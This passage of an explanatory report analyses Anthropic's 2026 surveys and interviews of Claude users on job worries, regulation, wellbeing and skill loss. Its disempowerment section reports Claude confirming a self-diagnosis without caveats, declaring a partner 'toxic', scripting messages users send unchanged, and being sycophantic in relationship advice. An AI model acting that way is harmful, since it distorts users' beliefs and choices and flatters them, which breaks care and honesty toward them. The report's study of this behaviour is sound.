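The interviews and the poll also conflict on jobs. In the interviews, people were more likely to see a threat to their own job if they worked in an occupation where Claude already does much of the work. The poll has a similar pattern by education, with postgraduate degree holders nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than people with a high school education or less. Yet people in the poll who use AI every day, many of whom must have jobs highly exposed to AI, worried less than those who don't use it.

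Both can be true, because one comparison is between kinds of job and the other is between amounts of use. Here is an invented example with 200 workers, chosen to reproduce the poll's 54% and 70%:

| | Worried among daily users | Worried among non-users | Worried in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed jobs | 23 of 40 (58%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 71 of 100 |
| Less exposed jobs | 4 of 10 (40%) | 57 of 90 (63%) | 61 of 100 |
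| All workers | 27 of 50 (54%) | 105 of 150 (70%) | 132 of 200 |

In both kinds of job, daily users are less worried than non-users. But workers in exposed jobs are more worried overall, even though four times as many of them use AI. For example, an accountant who uses AI every day may be less worried than an accountant who doesn't, but more worried than a plumber who uses it just as much.

Gallup, however, found that heavy AI users worry more, which leaves the matter unsettled. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, analysed four waves of Gallup's surveys of US employees between 2023 and early 2026. Those who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as those who used it a few times a month or a year. Workers in more exposed occupations were also more afraid. In the underlying working paper,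 *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (2026), frequent users' perceived risk was about 3 to 13 points higher, depending on the method.

The most likely explanation is that Gallup asked about people's own jobs, while Anthropic's poll asked whether they worried about AI-driven job loss. Many more people worry about job loss in general than expect to lose their own jobs. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that 18% of 23,717 US employees told Gallup in February 2026 that AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years. The figure was 23% among those whose employers had adopted AI. A programmer might also think that most people will find new work, yet still see a chatbot doing the tasks in their own job.

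The comparison groups also differ. Gallup compared workers who use AI frequently with workers who use it occasionally. Anthropic's comparison group doesn't use AI, and some of its members will be retired people who have no job to lose but worry about their grandchildren's prospects.

The distinction between one's own job and jobs in general also fits the fear that Hartley and colleagues found among heavier users, but not the optimism in Anthropic's June survey among people who delegated most. The way AI use affects workers' fear may also depend on conditions at work. Makridis found that the link between frequent AI use and fear was 6.8 points weaker among workers who felt most respected at work.

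### Government and the AI companies

Claude didn't ask its interviewees who should control AI, though 14.7% brought up weak laws or oversight. In the poll, 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. But privacy (56%) and child safety (52%) were the only two of eight areas where a majority wanted more than a minimal government role.

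Only 15% of the Americans polled trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution. Twenty percent trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. Anthropic had little to gain from publishing this result, which is some reassurance that it didn't choose its questions just to flatter the industry.

Anthropic cites the poll alongside its policy proposals, which include mandatory independent safety testing. Asked to pick the three steps most likely to make AI benefit humanity, 29% of respondents chose independent watchdogs with real power. More chose making companies legally liable for harm (47%) or putting safety before growth (44%), and 27% chose slowing development for safety.

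How much people used AI made little difference to their views on regulation. Of those who used it every day at work and at home, 74% wanted government involvement, about the same as in the whole population. These daily users had more trust in every institution, including AI companies. If Claude had asked its users about these subjects, they would probably have supported regulation about as much as the public did but trusted companies like Anthropic more.

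### Whether wider use will reduce concern

Anthropic suggests that its heaviest users may show where mainstream opinion is heading as more people adopt AI, in which case worry should fall. An independent poll gives reason to doubt this. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% of the 3,488 adults Pew surveyed in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. The margin of error is 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

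Pew's 71% and Anthropic's 64% measure different things, because people can expect job losses without worrying about them. But Pew's result makes it hard to dismiss the 64% as a product of YouGov's panel or Anthropic's list.

The trend is clearest among young adults, most of whom say they use chatbots. The share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 31% in 2021 to 39% in 2024 and 55% in 2026, according to McClain and Park. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years.

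Individual users may still be calmer about AI than their friends who avoid it. But if that is mainly because enthusiasts took it up first, people who start later, perhaps because their employer requires it, may stay as worried as they were before.

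## Follow-up studies of users' wellbeing, to December 2026

When Anthropic published the interviews in March 2026, it said its next interview study would ask whether Claude was making people's lives better in the ways they wanted. The December 2025 interviews couldn't answer that, because Claude had talked to each person only once. So the company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March, surveyed 624 of them again in September, and published the results on 2 December 2026. People who used Claude a lot were about as content as people who used it little. Those who used AI on purpose rather than out of habit rated their lives somewhat higher. The only wellbeing score that changed significantly over the six months was how capable people felt, which fell, especially among the youngest.

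### What Anthropic measured

The participants were active, paying users, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), a Chinese news report. They were therefore probably more committed to Claude than the 80,508 interviewees, who could take part with a free account. Anthropic combined a questionnaire with AI-conducted interviews and records of people's Claude use.

The questionnaire had four wellbeing measures: satisfaction with life, confidence in one's abilities, knowledge of one's beliefs and decisions, and closeness to other people. The measures draw on self-determination theory, the idea in psychology that people do well when they feel competent, free to make their own choices and connected to others.

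In March, 92% of respondents rated their capability positively, 85% their self-knowledge and 60% their relationships, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's 47-page report. About 70% said life was going well or very well, close to the US and world figures in the World Values Survey. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who can pay for Claude are probably better off than average, so we might have expected them to be more satisfied than the public.

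Claude also rated people's attitudes to AI from their interviews, this time with neutral as a separate category. About 80% were positive, 15% neutral and 6% negative. If the December interviews had a similar mix, most of the 33% that Anthropic labelled negative in its regional chart were neutral.

Anthropic wrote its own survey questions. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers quoted by Faisal, said it would have been "fairly easy" to use measures that psychologists had already validated. The new questions make the scores hard to compare with those from other studies. Comparisons within the group are less affected, since everyone answered the same questions.

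### How much people used Claude, and how deliberately

Time spent on Claude.ai, days active, number of conversations and time since joining had almost no correlation with any of the four scores. The top 5% and 1% of users by usage weren't significantly worse off, but those groups contain only about 110 and 22 people. With 22 people, the average has a margin of error of about 0.4 standard deviations, so the study could miss a fairly large difference.

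Heavier users of Claude Code, the programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with life and felt slightly more capable. Anthropic points out that income could explain part of this, because richer people can afford to use it more.

Anthropic measured deliberate use, which it calls intentionality, by asking how far people agreed with statements about their habits. In March, 86% said using AI was a considered choice and 76% felt in control of how much they used it, but 38% sometimes used it from habit when they didn't need it. People with higher intentionality scores did better on all four wellbeing measures:

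| Wellbeing measure | Correlation with deliberate use | Chance that someone in the more deliberate half is in the upper half on this measure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 | 62% |
| Relationships | 0.29 | 59% |
| Capability | 0.21 | 57% |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | 55% |

The last column converts each correlation *r* into a probability, ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, assuming the scores follow bell curves. The probability would be 50% if there were no link. Knowing how deliberately someone uses AI therefore helps only a little in guessing how satisfied they are.

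Some people give themselves high marks for everything, which creates correlations between unrelated questions. When Anthropic adjusted for this, the links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly strong, while the other two weakened. The link with self-knowledge was the strongest, but this may be partly because the questions were similar. The self-knowledge questions asked whether people rely on their own judgment when making decisions, and people who see themselves that way will probably also call their AI use a considered choice.

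### Why the link doesn't show a cause

The Spanish news agency Europa Press said in the headline of *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) that the way people use AI influences their wellbeing more than the time they spend on it. Anthropic's data can't establish any such influence.

A correlation between opening Claude out of habit, without really meaning to, and having few close friends could arise in two ways. The habit may displace friendships. Or, as Anthropic suggests, people who already feel cut off from others may turn to AI automatically when someone else would call a friend. Advice to use AI more deliberately would help much more in the first case.

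Age could also produce some of the link between deliberate use and self-knowledge. On the five-point scale of deliberate use, people aged 18 to 24 averaged 3.54 and people over 65 averaged 4.50. If older people also tend to have more self-knowledge, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

The same problem affects less favorable findings. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed people across all 50 states. By Faisal's account, daily AI users were 30% more likely to have moderate depression, but this could be because depressed people are more likely to talk to a chatbot.

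Experiments can test the effects of AI use more reliably because they assign it at random. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked their access to more than 30 assistants. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also met people in person more often. Mood and broader psychological wellbeing didn't change significantly.

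Two weeks after the experiment ended, 442 participants answered another survey. The 14-day group was still less lonely, and now also felt more competent and more in charge of their lives, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Those last two differences hadn't been significant at the end of the 14 days, so the findings need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. Participants knew they had given up AI, which could have affected how they described themselves.

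The fall in loneliness didn't depend on how long people had used AI each day. So Anthropic's finding that heavy and light users have similar relationships doesn't rule out that using AI at all makes people a little lonelier. Anthropic had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude.

### The fall in how capable people felt

Among the 624 people who answered twice, the average capability score fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, equivalent to one person in eleven dropping by a full point. Agreement with a statement about building new skills and knowledge fell the most, by 0.12.

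For people aged 18 to 24, 虎嗅网 and Faisal report a fall of 0.27 in the whole capability score, while 凤凰网 gives that figure for the statement about new skills. It probably refers to the whole score, which fell by 0.09 overall, since both Chinese reports say the fall in this age group was three times the overall one. According to 凤凰网, scores also fell among people aged 25 to 34, barely changed among those aged 35 to 54, and rose slightly among those over 55.

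The lower score may reflect slower learning rather than lost ability, which is the explanation Anthropic favours. Besides the statement about new skills, people were asked whether they could take on bigger challenges than a year earlier. Someone whose learning has slowed may give a lower answer to both while being just as skilled as before. Many young people also start a course or a job in September, which can make anyone feel less competent. The change could also be due to chance. If Anthropic used the usual 5% threshold on four unrelated scores, there would be a 19% chance that at least one appeared to change when none had.

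凤凰网 concluded that AI shouldn't be blamed for the fall, because it was unrelated to how much people used Claude, and those who increased their use felt slightly more capable. That conclusion is too strong, because the records don't cover use of other companies' chatbots, and a student who sees AI do in a minute what they have spent a year learning may feel less capable even if they rarely use it.

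A more serious weakness is that only 28% of the March group answered in September. Anthropic compared the same 624 people at both times, so the fall can't come from a change in who answered, but the people who left may have fared differently. Someone who gave up Claude because it was bad for them is probably less likely to fill out Anthropic's next survey. If the missing 1,568 people had lost an average of 0.2 points of life satisfaction and the other 624 had lost none, the average across the whole group would have fallen by 0.14 points, which is more than the fall in capability, and Anthropic would not have seen it.

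### Skills gained and lost

The study adds most to what the December interviewees said about learning and cognitive atrophy, because Claude asked people about their abilities in 535 of the new interviews. 虎嗅网 reports that 80% had improved or gained a skill, 29% had handed a skill over to AI, and 15% said one of their skills had deteriorated. In December, 8% had seen atrophy in themselves or others. The samples differ, but asking directly about skills probably brought out cases that hadn't come up before.

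A quarter of those aged 18 to 24 reported partly losing a skill, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. Besides coding and writing, people mentioned independent thinking, close reading and memory.

Some users were learning a skill that others were losing. Of the 125 mentions of writing code line by line, users described it as a new skill in 31%, had handed it to AI in 32% and were losing it in 17%. Anthropic suspects that beginners are gaining the skill, while experienced programmers practise it less as they move on to other work.

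Many of the gains may also depend on continued access to AI. People still relied on AI to use the skill in 69% of descriptions of new skills, compared with 39% of descriptions of existing skills that had improved. For example, a landscaper who builds an app with Claude might not be able to fix it without Claude.

People who had handed over or lost a skill didn't rate their overall capability significantly lower than others rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that they may count what AI can do as part of what they can do themselves. If so, the capability score is a poor measure of the harm people feared. To measure that harm, researchers would have to give people a task without AI and repeat it months later, which Anthropic didn't do.

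### Relationships

Another 578 interviews dealt with relationships. Nearly half of the participants (48%) said AI hadn't changed their relationships. Some had used it to make sense of their feelings or other people's (10%) or to prepare for a conversation (8%). But 7% now asked AI for help instead of asking people, 4% had substituted it for some emotional exchanges, and 5% described friction or distance.

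Asking a chatbot instead of a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet isn't emotional dependence, so these figures don't measure how common such dependence is. After giving up AI, some participants in Zhao and colleagues' study said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have typed into a chatbot. Users may not experience losing such small exchanges as a change in a relationship, which could be one reason Anthropic's relationship score stayed level.

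### Conversations that could undermine a user's judgment

People can't report a harm they haven't noticed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for one such harm, which they call disempowerment. They used Clio to analyze about 1.5 million Claude.ai chats from a week in December 2025, the same month as the interviews. They count someone as disempowered if that person ends up with less accurate beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their values.

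A student in Japan had told the interviewer something similar. Discussing where to draw the line in using AI, the student said that "it feels like Claude is drawing the line".

Because chats seldom show what came of them, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential: whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to such harm. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation from "none" to "severe", after a filter had removed purely technical ones, and people checked the ratings against their own. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives these rates:

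| Potential harm | Example of a severe or worrying case | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms someone's self-diagnosis of a rare disease without caveats | About 1 in 60 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | Claude declares a partner "toxic" and says what the user should prioritise | About 1 in 70 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | Claude scripts messages to a romantic interest, which the user sends unchanged | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 6,000 |

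Even if no conversation fell into two rows, only about 1 in 700 would be severe. But the risk varies widely by topic. About 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had disempowerment potential, compared with almost none of those about software.

These figures are shares of conversations, not of people. If conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs were spread evenly among users, someone with 100 conversations a month would have a 7% chance of having at least one that month. Anthropic found that the typical case involved a user who repeatedly asked for guidance on emotional decisions, so these conversations are probably concentrated among fewer people, who each have them more often.

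Rates this low are also sensitive to mistakes by the classifier. If it wrongly flagged just 5 harmless conversations in 10,000 as severe distortions of belief, about two thirds of the flags in that category would be false. (That error rate is invented.)

Users' ratings are the best argument against relying on self-report alone. People gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. When there were signs that they had acted on Claude's value judgments or sent messages it wrote, they approved less often than usual, and some wrote that they should have listened to their intuition. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them remained pleased with the conversations. Such a person could truthfully say in a survey that they know exactly what they believe and why, and score high for self-knowledge.

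In these rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic doesn't know why. People may have begun to trust AI with more personal matters, or the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

The analysis provides little information about cognitive atrophy because Sharma and colleagues deliberately left most loss of skill out of their definition. They compare such loss to forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS, which needn't stop anyone from going where they want.

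### What Anthropic did with the interview findings

The clearest result of the interviews was more research. Anthropic carried out the wellbeing study it had announced and started the Economic Index Survey to check the interviews' findings about work.

Changes in Claude are harder to trace to the interviews. In March, Anthropic wrote that the interviews inform how it builds Claude, and that it was treating common worries as signals for designing research and "updating our thinking". It also described working with scientists and nonprofits to find out where Claude needs to improve so that AI could do more of what people hoped it would do for society. These statements of intent don't include a specific change that an outsider could check.

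Anthropic has documented one change that addresses a worry from the interviews: training that halved Claude's sycophancy in guidance about relationships. Anthropic developed that training from an analysis of people's conversations with Claude, so it might well have done this without the interviews. Among participants in the wellbeing study, the share of conversations with clearly sycophantic replies also fell between spring and September, from 8% to 1% for women and from 2.6% to 0.5% for men. Anthropic attributes part of this decline to its work on the models.

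On 9 July 2026, Anthropic also introduced a way for people to reflect on how they use Claude. This fits the interviewees' worries about dependence, but the timing alone doesn't show that the interviews prompted it. If the feature makes people's use more deliberate, Anthropic could test whether this improves their wellbeing by offering it to a random half of users. Its survey couldn't establish this.
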